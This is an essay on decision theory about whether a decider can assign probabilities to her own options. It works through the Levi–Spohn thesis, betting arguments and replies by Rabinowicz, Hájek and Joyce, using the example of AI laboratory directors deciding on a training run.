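# Whether AI developers can predict the systems they are deciding to build

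## What it means to forecast a system you may or may not build

Decision theorists, who study how a person with given beliefs and aims should choose, have long disputed whether people can assign probabilities to their own actions while still choosing among them. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that they cannot, or at least should not. Neither was writing about AI, but the question applies to the companies that train the largest AI models and also forecast them, because a company's forecast of its next model is partly a forecast of its own decision to build it.

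### One laboratory, three sentences

Suppose the directors of an AI laboratory must decide this month whether to wait or to start a training run ten times the size of their last one. (A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working model.) They hope the new model will be able to finish, without help, a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month.

A forecaster with no say in the decision tells a newspaper, "They will probably have it by next year." A director tells investors, "We will have it by next year." The head of the training team tells the directors, "If we do the run, we will probably have it."

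The outsider is unsure whether the directors will order the run and whether the run would produce the model, and treats both as ordinary questions of fact. Chip purchases and the directors' habits are evidence about whether they will order the run, while results from earlier runs are evidence about what it would produce. The head of training predicts only what the run would produce, so he could be just as confident if he expected the directors to refuse.

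The director's sentence is harder to classify. If she were speaking after the vote, she would be reporting a decision and adding a guess about the engineering. But she is speaking before it, and what she describes depends on how she and her colleagues vote. She may be forecasting her own choice, much as the outsider does, or she may be announcing a target, a result that a developer intends to bring about by a date. Applied to her case, Levi and Spohn's claim is that she cannot forecast her own choice, or that she should not. For now, the laboratory counts as a single decider, as though one director had the only vote. Whether a company is enough like a person for that is a separate problem.

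### Credence, option, deliberation

The dispute is about credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The outsider might have a credence of 0.7 that the directors will order the run, which is less than a prediction in the everyday sense of naming what will happen. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek gives the example of a lottery with a million tickets, where he has a credence of one in a million that each ticket will win, without predicting which will win. Similarly, a director who gave 0.5 to running and 0.5 to waiting would have a credence in each option but predict neither.

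An option is an action the decider believes they can take or leave in the current choice. Ordering the run and waiting are both options for the directors, but the model turning out as capable as they hope is not. Some cases depend on how finely one describes the choice. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, uses the example of a journey. One can treat the whole journey as under the traveller's control by ignoring possible hindrances. Once the description includes the individual steps, the traveller can be uncertain of arriving, and the journey no longer counts as an act. Similarly, if chips may fail or the power supply may fall short, the directors' option is to order the run, and they can only expect that it will be completed.

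An option credence is a decider's credence that they will take a particular one of the options they are choosing among. Levi and Spohn objected to these credences, which are held only during deliberation, the weighing of options that ends in a choice. In January, before anyone has put the run on the agenda, the directors may think it 60 per cent likely that they will order it. After the vote they may be all but certain. Hájek, who rejects Levi and Spohn's thesis, grants that it is compatible with credences at both of those times.

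Two kinds of forecast remain. A conditional forecast, like the one the head of training made, is a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a named option. An unconditional forecast is a prediction made without assuming what the directors will choose, so the forecaster must also estimate how likely each choice is. In an invented example, the outsider has a credence of 0.8 that the model will exist next year if the run goes ahead, and 0.1 if the directors wait, since cheaper improvements to the present model might just be enough to produce it. If the outsider also has a credence of 0.7 that the run will go ahead, the unconditional credence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, so the outsider can fairly say that the model will probably exist.

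### The strong and the weak thesis

Wlodek Rabinowicz's 2002 paper *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* separates two claims that people had tended to conflate. The weak thesis is that an agent facing a choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero, to options" he is choosing among. The strong thesis is that he "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them.

Under the weak thesis, a director who is still deciding is not certain whether she will order the run or wait, but she may well have a credence of 0.7 that she will order it. Under the strong thesis, she has no credence of any value in either option. The strong thesis implies the weak one, since a person with no probability for an option does not have a probability of 1 for it. Many philosophers accept only the weak thesis.

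*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007), a reply to Rabinowicz, criticized the wording of the weak thesis. A decider can be certain of some things about the choice, as the directors can be sure that they will do exactly one of running and waiting. Levi also distinguished an option with probability 0 from one that the decider has ruled out. In a choice among infinitely many alternatives, each might have probability 0 without being ruled out. His own version of the weak thesis is that the decider must regard every option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the decider fully believes excludes it. The amendment makes little practical difference to a choice between two options.

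The thesis that a decider does not assign probabilities to her own options has been stated in different ways. Spohn requires that an adequate formal model of a decision contain no probabilities for acts. Hájek states the thesis as a requirement of rationality, so a decider who has credences about her options is irrational. Levi denied that he or Spohn had ever held such credences to be impossible, or incoherent without further assumptions. In his view a decider could assign them, but should not treat them as credences that settle which bets are fair. So a director who puts the chance of building a system at "seventy per cent" during the meeting to decide on it is not a counterexample, because Levi would reply that she should not use that number in her deliberation.

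Rabinowicz also mentions a milder reading, in which a person lacks the prediction only while acting as the decider and can regain it by stepping out of that role. The director who cannot assign a probability to her own vote while she weighs the budget might be able to do so when a colleague asks her over lunch. Spohn suggested something similar in 1978.

The thesis applies only to the decider's own options, so its defenders don't object to an outsider who gives the run a credence of 0.7. It also applies only to unconditional credences, so it doesn't rule out the head of training's sentence, even when the directors say it. On most versions, it applies only to the present choice. Levi held that people can predict their own later choices in the same way they predict other people's. Directors who are deciding whether to do the run may therefore have a credence that they will release the model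 next year, provided they don't regard the release as something they are settling now. Defenders have disagreed about this last limit. Frederic Schick, who defended the weak thesis, also applied it to options that a person expects to face in future. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seemed to entertain such an extension in 1978 but allowed credences about one's future acts in 1999.

Spohn and Levi both extended the strong thesis beyond choices to every event whose probability, in the decider's eyes, depends on what they choose. Anyone who knows the outsider's credence of 0.59 in the model, along with the conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.1, can calculate the credence in the run: (0.59 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.7. A director with an unconditional credence in the model and the two conditional ones would therefore have an option credence, even if she had never considered it. So the thesis covers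 the directors' forecast of their own model. It would also cover their forecast of a rival's model if they thought the rival was more likely to start a large run should they start theirs. They may still forecast next winter's weather like anyone else, because it doesn't depend on their vote.

### From Ramsey to Hájek

Frank Ramsey, who showed how to measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept, came close to this idea before it had a name. In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript published after his death, he wrote that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". On this view, other people, or I myself later on, can treat what I do now as a sign of what came before, but for me, as I act, it bears only on the future.

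Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point to two further remarks in the same manuscript. Ramsey thought one can have a degree of belief in a result given an action "without a definite degree of belief" in the action, because the action is not "an intellectual problem" for the person considering it. This allows the head of training's sentence. In a footnote, Ramsey added that one can wonder about one's own future conduct ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by treating one's future self as a separate person. It is debatable whether Ramsey held the strong thesis. Liu and Price find no room for option credences in his theory of belief, while Hájek sees no argument for the thesis in the "contingency" passage and suspects that Ramsey would have been happy to assign the probabilities.

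The economist G. L. S. Shackle held a version of the weak thesis in 1958, and Rabinowicz's list of its later adherents includes Schick, Levi and Richard Jeffrey. They differed over whether a decider lacks certainty, belief or knowledge about the choice. Jeffrey's inclusion is surprising because his decision theory, published in 1965, gave a probability to every proposition, including propositions about what the decider does. He ruled out certainty about one's choice but kept credences about it.

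In a 1977 paper, Spohn criticized Jeffrey's theory for assigning probabilities to acts. Most of the paper is a technical comparison of decision models, and the principle that acts have no probabilities appears in a short preliminary section. Spohn thought it so obvious that it "scarcely needs mentioning". "Probably anyone will find it absurd", he wrote, to suppose that people have subjective probabilities for things under their own control. Hájek quoted that sentence almost forty years later and replied that he did not find the idea absurd.

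Levi reached the strong thesis after Spohn, and said that Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld had pushed him to it. He argued for it in papers of 1989 and 1991, collected in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), and most philosophers now know it by his slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek disliked the word "prediction", for the reason the lottery shows, and renamed it the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". A reflexive credence is a credence about one's own choice. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), a companion to their paper on Ramsey, uses both names for the same claim. The arguments on either side depend largely on what it would mean to bet on one's own choice, and on whether an option credence could be useful to the person who has it.

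### What laboratories have to do with it

None of these works is about AI developers. Any implications for an AI laboratory are inferred from the general thesis and hold only as far as that thesis does.

Whether the strong thesis is right affects how one should read an announcement. When a director says "We will have it by next year" before the vote on whether to build the system, the thesis implies that she is either not reporting an ordinary credence or reporting one she ought not to rely on when she votes. If so, a reader would do better to take her sentence as a target, or as the head of training's conditional forecast with the "if" dropped. If the thesis is wrong, she may be forecasting just as an outsider does, and one can fairly compare her record with the outsider's. The same words raise no such difficulty the day after the vote. Readers also have reason to discount claims from a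 laboratory that is raising money, because it has a motive to overstate what it will achieve, but the thesis would apply even to a laboratory that had no such motive and told investors exactly what it thought.

It also affects whom to ask. Suppose a regulator wants to know, before the vote, the chance that the model will exist next year. On the strong thesis, the directors can supply the 0.8 and the 0.1, which they probably know more about than anyone else, but the 0.7 has to come from somebody who is not making the choice. If Hájek and Rabinowicz are right, the regulator can ask the directors for all three numbers, and may get a better 0.7 from them than from any outsider, since they know which way they are leaning. The weak thesis alone would hardly change the regulator's questions, except that a 1 or a 0 for the run would be a sign that the directors had already decided.

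## The case that deciders should not assign probabilities to their own options

Most of the case rests on arguments about betting. Philosophers who measure a person's credences by the bets she would accept find that the method breaks down, or gives strange answers, when she bets on what she is about to do. Spohn also gave a shorter argument, which doesn't involve bets, that a decider never needs a probability for her own act. Levi came to rely on that argument too.

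### How a bet measures a belief

Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it snows on New Year's Day. A man would buy the ticket for at most 90, and if he already had one, he would sell it for no less than 90. His betting rate for snow is that price divided by the prize, 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45, and on the betting view of belief this is also his credence in snow. With that credence, he expects the ticket to return 0.45 × 200 = 90 on average, so at a price of 90 he has no reason to prefer buying to selling.

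Rabinowicz, the source of these figures, lists the method's assumptions. There must be a single price below which the man is willing to buy the bet and above which he is willing to sell it. His rate must also stay the same when the prize changes, so that if he would pay 90 for a prize of 200, he would pay 9 for a prize of 20. This is plausible for modest sums, and one can extend it to large ones by measuring prices and prizes by how much they matter to him. He also must not suspect that the bookmaker knows something about the weather, because then the offer itself would lower his credence. Theorists therefore imagine a bookmaker with no hidden motives, or a random device that generates the offers.

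The method is appealing partly because it explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. If a person's betting rates break those rules, a bookmaker can trade him a set of tickets, each at a price he thinks fair, that together lose him money whatever happens.

The assumption of a constant rate matters most when people bet on their own choices. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if it snows has a rate of 2/3, and so does one that costs 4 and pays 6. A person should want both tickets if their credence in snow is above 2/3, and neither if it is below.

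### A bet on training

Suppose that waiting is worth 4 units more than training to the director who must decide whether to start the large training run. A bookmaker offers her, for 10, a ticket that pays 15 if she orders the run. She buys it and trains, because she gains 5 from the ticket, more than the 4 she gives up by not waiting. If the ticket instead cost 4 and paid 6, she would gain only 2 from it by training, so she would refuse it and wait. She accepts one ticket and refuses the other although both have the same betting rate, 2/3.

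Rabinowicz devised these numbers to spell out an argument that Spohn had made in a few lines. Other prices show the oddity more clearly. The director would buy a ticket on training that costs 94 and pays 100, because she would gain 6, but she would refuse one that costs 1 and pays 4, because she would gain only 3. If a man bet on snow this way, paying 94% of the payout for one ticket but refusing another at 25%, nobody could tell from his bets how likely he thought snow was. The director's choices make sense because she can make sure that she wins, so she considers only what she would gain. In Spohn's view, what she would lose is irrelevant because she need never lose it.

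So no number is her betting rate for training. If her credence is what her betting rate measures, she has no credence that she will train. Rabinowicz notes that the argument works against any rate below 1 but not against a rate of exactly 1, because a ticket that costs more than its prize cannot leave the winner better off.

### From two options to four

Levi arrived at a rate of exactly 1 by considering a bet on the option the decider prefers. Suppose the bookmaker's ticket pays 10 if the director waits. The offer increases her options from two to four, because she can combine either act with buying or refusing the ticket.

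| What the director does | Worth to her if the ticket costs 9 | Worth to her if the ticket costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, with the ticket | 5 | 4 |
| Waits, without the ticket | 4 | 4 |
| Trains, with the ticket | −9 | −10 |
| Trains, without the ticket | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 9, waiting with the ticket is the best of the four. At 10 she breaks even on the ticket if she waits, and above 10 she would do better to wait without it. So the most she would pay is the whole prize, and her rate for waiting is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If her rate is her credence, she is certain that she will wait. Levi stressed that the price is exactly 10, without even a tiny discount for doubt. He therefore took the result to mean absolute certainty, which rules out training as a serious possibility, whereas merely giving training a probability of 0 might not.

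Spohn concluded that the director has no betting rate, and Levi that she has a rate of 1 if she has one at all. Both results hold, for different prizes, if she can sell tickets as well as buy them. If a ticket on waiting has a prize of 3, she would pay up to 3 for it. She would not sell it for less than 3, because she would still want to wait and would then have to pay out more than she had received. Her buying and selling prices meet at 3, which gives a rate of 1. If the prize is 15, she would pay up to 15 for the ticket, but she would also sell it for 5, since she could keep the 5, order the run and owe nothing, which beats the 4 from waiting. No single price separates buying from selling, so she has no rate. Levi's figure therefore holds for prizes no larger than the difference between the options, and Spohn's conclusion holds for larger prizes, so in neither case can the director have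 a betting rate of 0.7.

### Principles with nothing to rule out

Being certain of one's own choice is not a contradiction, so Levi needed a further step. Under his version of the weak thesis, every option must be a serious possibility for the decider. If the director is certain that she will wait, training is not a serious possibility, so it is no longer one of her options. Waiting is then her only option, and it is the best one.

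The same thing happens when she has three options, two equally good and one worse. She would pay up to the full prize for a ticket that pays out if she takes either of the good ones. That makes her certain that she won't take the worst, so it is no longer an option for her. In any decision, this leaves only what Levi calls admissible options, those that already satisfy the principles of rational choice.

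Levi found this unacceptable because a principle of choice is meant, at least sometimes, to narrow down the permissible options. "Take the option with the highest expected value" is useful to the director because it can rule out starting the run. If every inferior option is already unavailable to her before she applies the principle, it never excludes anything. Levi called such principles vacuously applicable.

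Levi had raised this worry earlier, in *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice* (1993), which Rabinowicz cites with the date 1989. It distinguishes using the principles of rationality to explain and predict behaviour, to set a standard of health for deliberating people, and to help perplexed deciders regulate their own conduct. Levi argued that principles which serve as norms for self-criticism cannot also serve as laws for prediction. If the director criticizes her own leanings by asking which option is better, she has to allow that she might take the worse one. If she uses the same principle to predict her choice, she has already assumed that she will take the better one, which leaves her nothing to criticize. Levi added in a note that beings who satisfied the principles completely would have no use for self-criticism, and that the principles would then explain their behaviour.

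Levi's argument starts from four claims that cannot all be true: the decider has credences in her options, these credences are her betting rates, every option is a serious possibility for her, and principles of choice sometimes rule out an option. Levi gave up the credences, but he said explicitly that someone else could keep them and accept principles that never rule anything out, without contradiction.

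### Whether a ticket settles the act

Rabinowicz replied that someone who buys a ticket on an action may still not perform it. "Betting on an action is not the same as deciding to perform it", he wrote. The director might pay 10 for the ticket that pays 15 if she trains, and then lose her nerve and wait. If she trains, she gains 5. If she waits, she gets the 4 from waiting less the 10 she paid. If she thinks she has a 0.6 chance of training once she holds the ticket, buying it is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (4 − 10) = 0.6 to her. Refusing it and waiting is worth 4, so the amount she stands to lose does matter, contrary to what Spohn said.

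To rule this out, Spohn would have to assume that the director is certain she will do whatever is best for her. But if she is certain of that and can work out which option is best, she is certain of her choice. That contradicts the weak thesis, which Spohn surely did not want to deny.

Rabinowicz made a similar objection to Levi. The ticket that costs 10 and pays 10 if she waits can at best return her money, so she should refuse it if she has any doubt that she will wait. Levi showed that she would accept waiting and the ticket together, and waiting by itself, but it doesn't follow that she would accept the ticket by itself. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who would gladly change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if he had any doubt that he would change lanes.

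Levi replied in 2007 that a bet on one's own current option can't be separated from the choice of that option. Once the bookmaker has made the offer, the director chooses among the four combinations. Calling "wait, with the ticket" one of her options assumes that she will carry it out if she chooses it, so she can't doubt that she will wait once she has chosen it. She could consider the ticket by itself only if someone or something else settled whether the run went ahead and she chose only whether to buy the ticket. She could then have any credence about the run that her evidence supported, and her own preference would be irrelevant unless she gave way to wishful thinking. But she would no longer be deliberating about the run, so Levi concluded that the objection supported him. He also denied that a person has a single betting rate for an act in every setting, since the rate depends on what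 she knows and which choices are hers to make.

This removes the doubt about whether she will follow through, provided the act and the bet really are one choice. But Levi conceded that if a decider who controls the act has a betting rate at all, it does not show how probable she thinks it is that she will do it. His critics would agree. He presented the argument as conditional on the assumption that credences and betting rates coincide, and admitted that his earlier versions had not said so. A critic can therefore reject the assumption and keep the credences.

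The two also disagreed about ties. Rabinowicz argued that if waiting and training are equally good, the director would pay the full prize for a ticket on either, so by Levi's method both have a probability of 1, which is absurd. Levi agreed that it would be absurd and replied that no rational person would pay the full prize for both tickets. That is true of buying both together, but if the bookmaker offers only one, whichever it is, she can pay the full prize for it and take the option it names without losing anything. A better defence is that she would also sell either ticket for next to nothing and then take the other option, so in a tie she has no fair price for either ticket.

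### Later acts and forgotten bets

Rabinowicz rebuilt Spohn's argument so that the director need not be certain of anything. With no ticket on offer, she thinks she is unlikely to train. When the bookmaker offers her the ticket that costs 10 and pays 15, she thinks she would probably train if she bought it, and so she thinks she will probably buy it. The offer has raised her credence that she will train. A betting rate is supposed to be a standing readiness to take bets if they are offered, so it cannot measure a credence that changes whenever a bet is offered.

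This improved version proves too much. Suppose the bookmaker offers the director a ticket that pays if she releases the model next year. Holding the ticket would give her a reason to release it, so the offer raises her credence that she will. By the same reasoning, she has no credence about what she will do next year. Hájek similarly objects that Spohn does not mention deliberation in his original argument, so it ought to apply to all one's future acts. This conclusion is unwelcome at least to Levi, who allowed that people can predict their own later choices.

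Spohn gave an answer of a kind in 1977. He imagined saying, "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." He took this to mean that he was unlikely to get into a situation where wearing shorts outdoors would be best, because the temperature was unlikely to pass 20 degrees and nobody was likely to offer him a thousand marks to do it or make shorts the fashion. In his view, the remark did not express a genuine probability for an act, and it would be out of place once he had to make up his mind about the shorts. If Spohn is right, a director who says in January that the laboratory probably won't release the model next year is forecasting the circumstances she will face. But she is also forecasting the release only if she expects to do what is best in those circumstances, and Rabinowicz's doubt applies to that expectation too.

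Another solution is to imagine that the director forgets the bet. The bookmaker tells her that if she buys the ticket on next year's release, she will immediately forget buying it and be reminded only after the date has passed. The ticket then gives her no motive to decide either way next year, so the price she will pay for it today measures what she now believes about the release. This assumption is unrealistic, but so is the assumption that the bookmaker has no private information, which the method needs even for bets on the weather.

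The improved argument would fail altogether if forgetting worked for today's vote as well as for next year's release. Rabinowicz replies on the defender's behalf that the director bets and decides at the same moment, so she has no time to forget. He accepts this reply within limits, granting that a deliberating person has no credences for her current options if credences are simply betting rates.

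He himself concluded that credences are strengths of belief, not betting rates. Bets usually reveal beliefs because beliefs guide action, and betting is an action. When the offer of a bet changes the belief, bets can no longer measure it, but that does not mean there is no belief.

He also devised a bet that would not change the belief. The director agrees to a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if training goes ahead, without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. She assigns no probability to either, so the agreement gives her no reason to favour training or waiting. If her credence in training is 2/3, the ticket is worth 10 to her, and she loses nothing on average whether she buys or sells. If her credence is 1/2, the ticket is worth 7.5, so she would lose 2.5 on average by buying and gain 2.5 by selling. If she is cautious and judges the agreement by the worse of its two sides,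 she will refuse it in the second case, and will agree only when the price divided by the prize equals her credence.

This gives the option credence a counterpart in betting, but one that is hardly usable. It depends on the cautious rule, and Rabinowicz notes that under the rule Levi favoured for such cases, the decider would refuse to bet even when the price matches her credence, because she could still lose money. He also admits that real people nearly always have some inkling of which side they will end up on, and that eliciting a decider's credences in this way is "not a promising enterprise".

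### Certainty, doubt and working it out

Hájek rejected the link between credence and betting more bluntly. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he bet on it and stood to win a million dollars, his credence would drop sharply as soon as he placed the bet, because the prize would keep him awake. The bet interferes with what he is betting on, and so does a bet on his own choice. In his view, this shows a limit of the betting method and nothing special about deliberation.

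Hájek added that Levi himself had refused to treat credences as betting rates in another debate. Some philosophers argue that a person who revises her credences by anything other than the standard rule will accept a series of bets, each of which she considers fair at the time, that together guarantee a loss. Levi replied that she would see the loss coming and decline some of the bets. But then she would be declining bets that are fair according to her own credences, and Hájek is right that this is hard to reconcile with equating credences and betting rates. Levi later said that his argument against assigning probabilities to one's own options is conditional on that equation, which softens the inconsistency but gives no reason to accept the equation.

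Hájek objected to the vacuity argument on the grounds that rational people need not be sure of their own rationality. The director has to judge from evidence whether she will choose well, and the evidence can hardly remove all doubt, especially since she may change before the vote. But Levi derived her certainty that she will choose rationally from the price she would pay for the ticket, so anyone who accepts the derivation must accept the certainty. Hájek's point works better as a reason to reject the derivation, since a method that makes every deliberating person certain of her own rationality is probably measuring something other than belief.

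The director could be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. She may spend weeks comparing costs and test results, and both options remain possible for her until she finishes. Levi might answer that an ideally rational decider sees at once which option is best. Hájek replies that such a decider would have nothing to deliberate about, so the slogan would have to become "rationality crowds out deliberation."

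This objection seems to me the most damaging of Hájek's because it applies to the example's starting assumption. The betting arguments begin with a director for whom waiting is already worth 4 more than training. In a real decision about a training run, most of the work is finding out whether that figure is 4 or −4. Until she knows, she can't tell which ticket she could be sure of winning.

Hájek and Levi also disagree about what "available" means. Hájek says that when he is certain he will order red wine, he is still able to order white, so white is available to him in the ordinary sense. Levi's narrower sense excludes whatever the decider is certain she won't do. Rabinowicz also calls that exclusion controversial and suggests a milder rule, that an act is not an option if the person believes she wouldn't do it even after serious thought. This rule would not exclude starting the run for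 a director who is certain she won't start it because she is certain nobody will raise the matter, but who believes she might well start it if somebody did.

Hájek's remaining objections are less damaging to Levi's argument. He points out that two equally good options are both admissible, yet a person with only those two still has a real choice to make. That person might toss a coin and give each option a credence of 1/2. Levi can accept this, because he objects only to principles that never rule out any option in any choice. Hájek also points out that Levi's reasoning doesn't show why a decider with several options couldn't have credences in only some of them.

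### Probabilities that do no work

Spohn's other argument does not depend on betting. In the running example, waiting was worth 4 more than training. That figure could arise if the new model would be worth 20 to the director and the run would cost her 18. Suppose her credence that the model will exist next year is 0.8 if she orders the run and 0.1 if she waits. Training is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 18 = −2 and waiting is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, so she waits.

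The director's credence that she will order the run does not appear in that calculation. The calculation uses only what would follow from each act and how much she would like it, so the result is the same whether her option credence is 0.7 or 0.07. Spohn wrote that the decider chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". He also saw no sense in ascribing an option credence to the director at all. Decision models, as he understood them, describe the beliefs and desires that show in what people choose and prefer, and nobody could tell from her choices or preferences what her option credence was.

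Levi did not call option credences incoherent, but he agreed in 2007 that they play no useful role. He described them as a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that accompanies deliberation without affecting it. He prohibited using them to calculate expected values.

Suppose the director comes into the meeting with a credence of 0.7 that she will order the run. A chip supplier offers her a discount that would be worth 10 if the run goes ahead, for a fee of 6.5 that she must pay now. She should decline, because paying and training would leave her with 3.5, while declining and waiting would leave her with 4. But with a credence of 0.7 the discount appears to be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so paying 6.5 looks like a small gain. An outsider with the same credence would be right to buy the same claim on the run, because nothing he does affects whether the run happens. Levi's rule forbids the director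 from valuing the discount as the outsider does. Suppose instead that she had to decide about the discount this month and could not settle the run until next year. Levi would then allow her one credence that she will order the run if she buys the discount, and another if she declines it. He would still not allow her the overall 0.7, because the discount would make the run more attractive to her, so the chance of the run would depend on what she chooses now.

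Rabinowicz answered that it isn't enough for Spohn to show that option credences are useless. Before deliberating, the director had a credence of 0.7, based on evidence that she still has and remembers. Starting the meeting doesn't undermine that evidence. If the credence does no harm, she has no reason to give it up. Like Hájek, he also thought that deciders could use such credences in the deliberation itself.

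Hájek borrowed another reply from Edward Elliott. In the standard theory that Spohn started from, a decider's preferences about events outside her control also play no part in her choice. A farmer choosing between two seeds may prefer rain to drought, but this makes no difference to his decision if rain would benefit both crops equally. It would be odd to conclude that he has no preference about rain. Similarly, the director could have an option credence even if it is irrelevant to her choice.

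I think these replies refute Spohn's conclusion that it makes no sense to ascribe option credences to people. They don't affect his narrower claim that a model doesn't need such credences if it only ranks the director's options, since the calculation above didn't use them.

### If credence is not a readiness to bet

Liu and Price argue that the two sides often disagree more about what to call a credence than about what goes on in the decider's mind. If one defines credence as Ramsey did, through the choices a person would make, deliberation does exclude credences about one's own options. But they add that it is trivial to extend Ramsey's model so that deliberation no longer excludes them.

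Even if credence is strength of belief and bets are only one sign of it, the betting arguments still show that no ordinary bet can measure a decider's credence in her current options. Rabinowicz accepted this, and Hájek's sleepless night illustrates it. Someone who doubts an outsider's 0.7 for the run can ask what odds the outsider would accept. Asking the director the same question would reveal how much money it would take to change her mind. This calls for care with markets on AI releases if the people who decide the releases can trade in them.

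The vacuity argument is weaker. Without the bets, the director's credence in waiting does not have to be 1. If she has a credence of 0.9 that she will wait and 0.1 that she will train, training remains possible and the principles of choice still have an option to exclude. The argument still works against a decider who is certain she will choose rationally and has already worked out which option is best. But the weak thesis, which Levi needed as a premise, already forbids that certainty.

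Spohn's observation that the director can rank her options without an option credence doesn't depend on bets, and neither does Levi's rule against using one to value the discount. Spohn also argues that because option credences don't show in choices, it makes no sense to ascribe them. That argument depends on a view close to the betting definition, that credences serve only to explain what people choose and prefer.

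At least one argument for the thesis does not start from bets. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposed that choices should satisfy a principle of acyclicity, which bans a certain kind of circle. He compared it to the principles that Bertrand Russell and others had used to block the logical paradoxes. He offered it as a general guiding rule and derived from it Levi's and Spohn's claims about predicting one's own choices, along with limits on the probabilities a person may start from. If the principle is sound, a director would violate it by basing her vote partly on her forecast of the vote, whatever she would pay for a bet on the outcome.

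## The case that one can predict a choice while making it

A director may have a credence in how she will vote even though no bet could measure it. Rabinowicz, Hájek and the decision theorist James M. Joyce all hold that people can have such credences while they deliberate, but they do not all mean the same thing. Hájek's option credence is an ordinary opinion based on evidence, like an outsider's. Joyce's forms as the director makes up her mind, and she may ignore the earlier evidence. Anyone using her credence would need to know which kind it is.

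### Doubt about one's own vote

Hájek begins with the fact that people who are still deliberating are uncertain what they will do. Probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so he expects it to cover this case too, and thinks anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it.

The exception would make credences change in odd ways. On the strong thesis, the director loses her credence of 0.7 in the run when she starts deliberating, and acquires a new one, close to 1 or 0, after the vote. Bayesians hold that people should revise their credences only in response to evidence, by a rule called conditionalization. Losing the first credence breaks this rule because, as Rabinowicz also noted, starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence. In its standard form, the rule can't produce the new credence either, although she has by then learned how she voted. It requires dividing by her earlier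 credence in what she learned, and she had none while deliberating. Hájek concludes that orthodox Bayesian standards require option credences.

Defenders of the thesis could adopt the milder reading that Rabinowicz mentions, on which the director keeps her credence throughout but cannot consult it in her role as decider. They would no longer need to explain why her credence vanishes, but they would have to admit that she has one.

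Hájek also finds it easy to compare the probabilities of his own options. In a restaurant he thinks himself more likely to order red wine than to order red wine and then port, and less likely still to order a shot of petrol. These examples prove little. Anyone must think the wine at least as likely as the wine with port, and someone who would never consider the petrol doesn't have it as an option in Levi's sense. Hájek's other example is better. While someone is choosing between two universities, the dean of one raises its salary offer by $10,000. That person would naturally think they were now more likely to accept it, although they haven't finished deliberating. A defender of the view that one can't predict a choice while making it would have to say that the offer has only become more attractive.

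In another case the decider doesn't know whose decision she is thinking about. Suppose a consultant gives the director an anonymous file on somebody who must decide about a training run, listing the person's budget, test results and habits. She reads it and assigns a credence of 0.7 to the run going ahead. Then she learns that the file describes her. Hájek finds it odd that her credence should vanish, since she has lost no evidence. Levi could reply that she has learned something important, which is that the decision is hers to make.

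That reply doesn't help in a variation where the director has two files and knows that one is hers, but is only 99.9 per cent sure which. To be certain of obeying the thesis, she must avoid assigning credences to the choices in either file, including the one that almost certainly describes a stranger.

The last conflict Hájek raises is between the thesis and the habit of deferring to experts. If the director regards an outsider as an expert on what she will do, and he tells her that the chance of the run is 0.7, then by her own standards her credence should be 0.7. The thesis rules out her having any credence about it. But the conflict arises only if she still regards him as an expert on this question while she is deciding it, and a defender of the thesis would deny that she should.

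### Better evidence than the onlookers have

The philosopher Huw Price argued that from the decider's own point of view there is no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek replied that she usually has plenty, beginning with her past choices and those of similar people. She may also notice a slight inclination towards one option, a "tickle" that no observer could detect. An outsider can find out that the directors approved seven of the last ten large runs, but only the director deciding on the next one knows that she has been worrying about its cost for a week. Hájek thinks it strange to allow an observer a credence about the choice while denying one to the decider, who has better evidence.

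Price also argued that the decider has a special authority about her own actions, which "trumps" any mere prediction of them. Hájek accepted this authority but drew the opposite conclusion, that if anyone has to go without a credence, it should be the onlookers, who lack that authority. Liu and Price answer that the decider's special knowledge comes from settling the question, not from having better evidence about it beforehand.

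Some philosophers suspect that people who predict their own choices treat themselves as mere objects, moved by causes outside their control. Hájek found a version of this argument in the work of Jennie Louise, who did not fully endorse it. He objected that the argument would apply equally to onlookers. They can predict the director's vote while accepting that she is free, for instance by imagining themselves in her place, so she should be able to predict it without denying her own freedom.

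By 2015 Price had moved some way towards his critics. In a talk that year he suggested that a decider may have credences about her choice, but that they are "muted", meaning that they don't guide the choice as credences normally do. Hájek welcomed this as a retreat from the strong thesis. Price's suggestion is also close to what Levi had already conceded when he called such credences a useless by-product.

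### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Joyce set out his view in a 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price quote at length. He agrees that it is always bad reasoning to think "I am likely to do it, so I should" or "I am unlikely to do it, so I shouldn't." But he thinks a decider can have option credences and avoid this mistake by leaving them out when she calculates what her options are worth. He also grants that ordinary bets cannot measure these credences, though in his view this makes them hard to measure, not incoherent.

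His own account depends on distinguishing an act from the decision to do it. Someone who regards the run as under her control believes that if she decides to order it, she will order it. So all her evidence about whether she will order it is evidence about what she will decide.

Beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. If the director is convinced that she has decided on the run, she will order it, whereas being convinced that the chips will arrive in May does nothing to bring them. Joyce follows the philosopher David Velleman, who held that people have "epistemic freedom" about such beliefs. If believing either of two things would make it true, a person can justifiably believe whichever she likes, whatever her other evidence, because the belief will supply its own evidence. Joyce extends this to degrees of confidence, so that any rise in a person's confidence about her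 decision is evidence for that rise.

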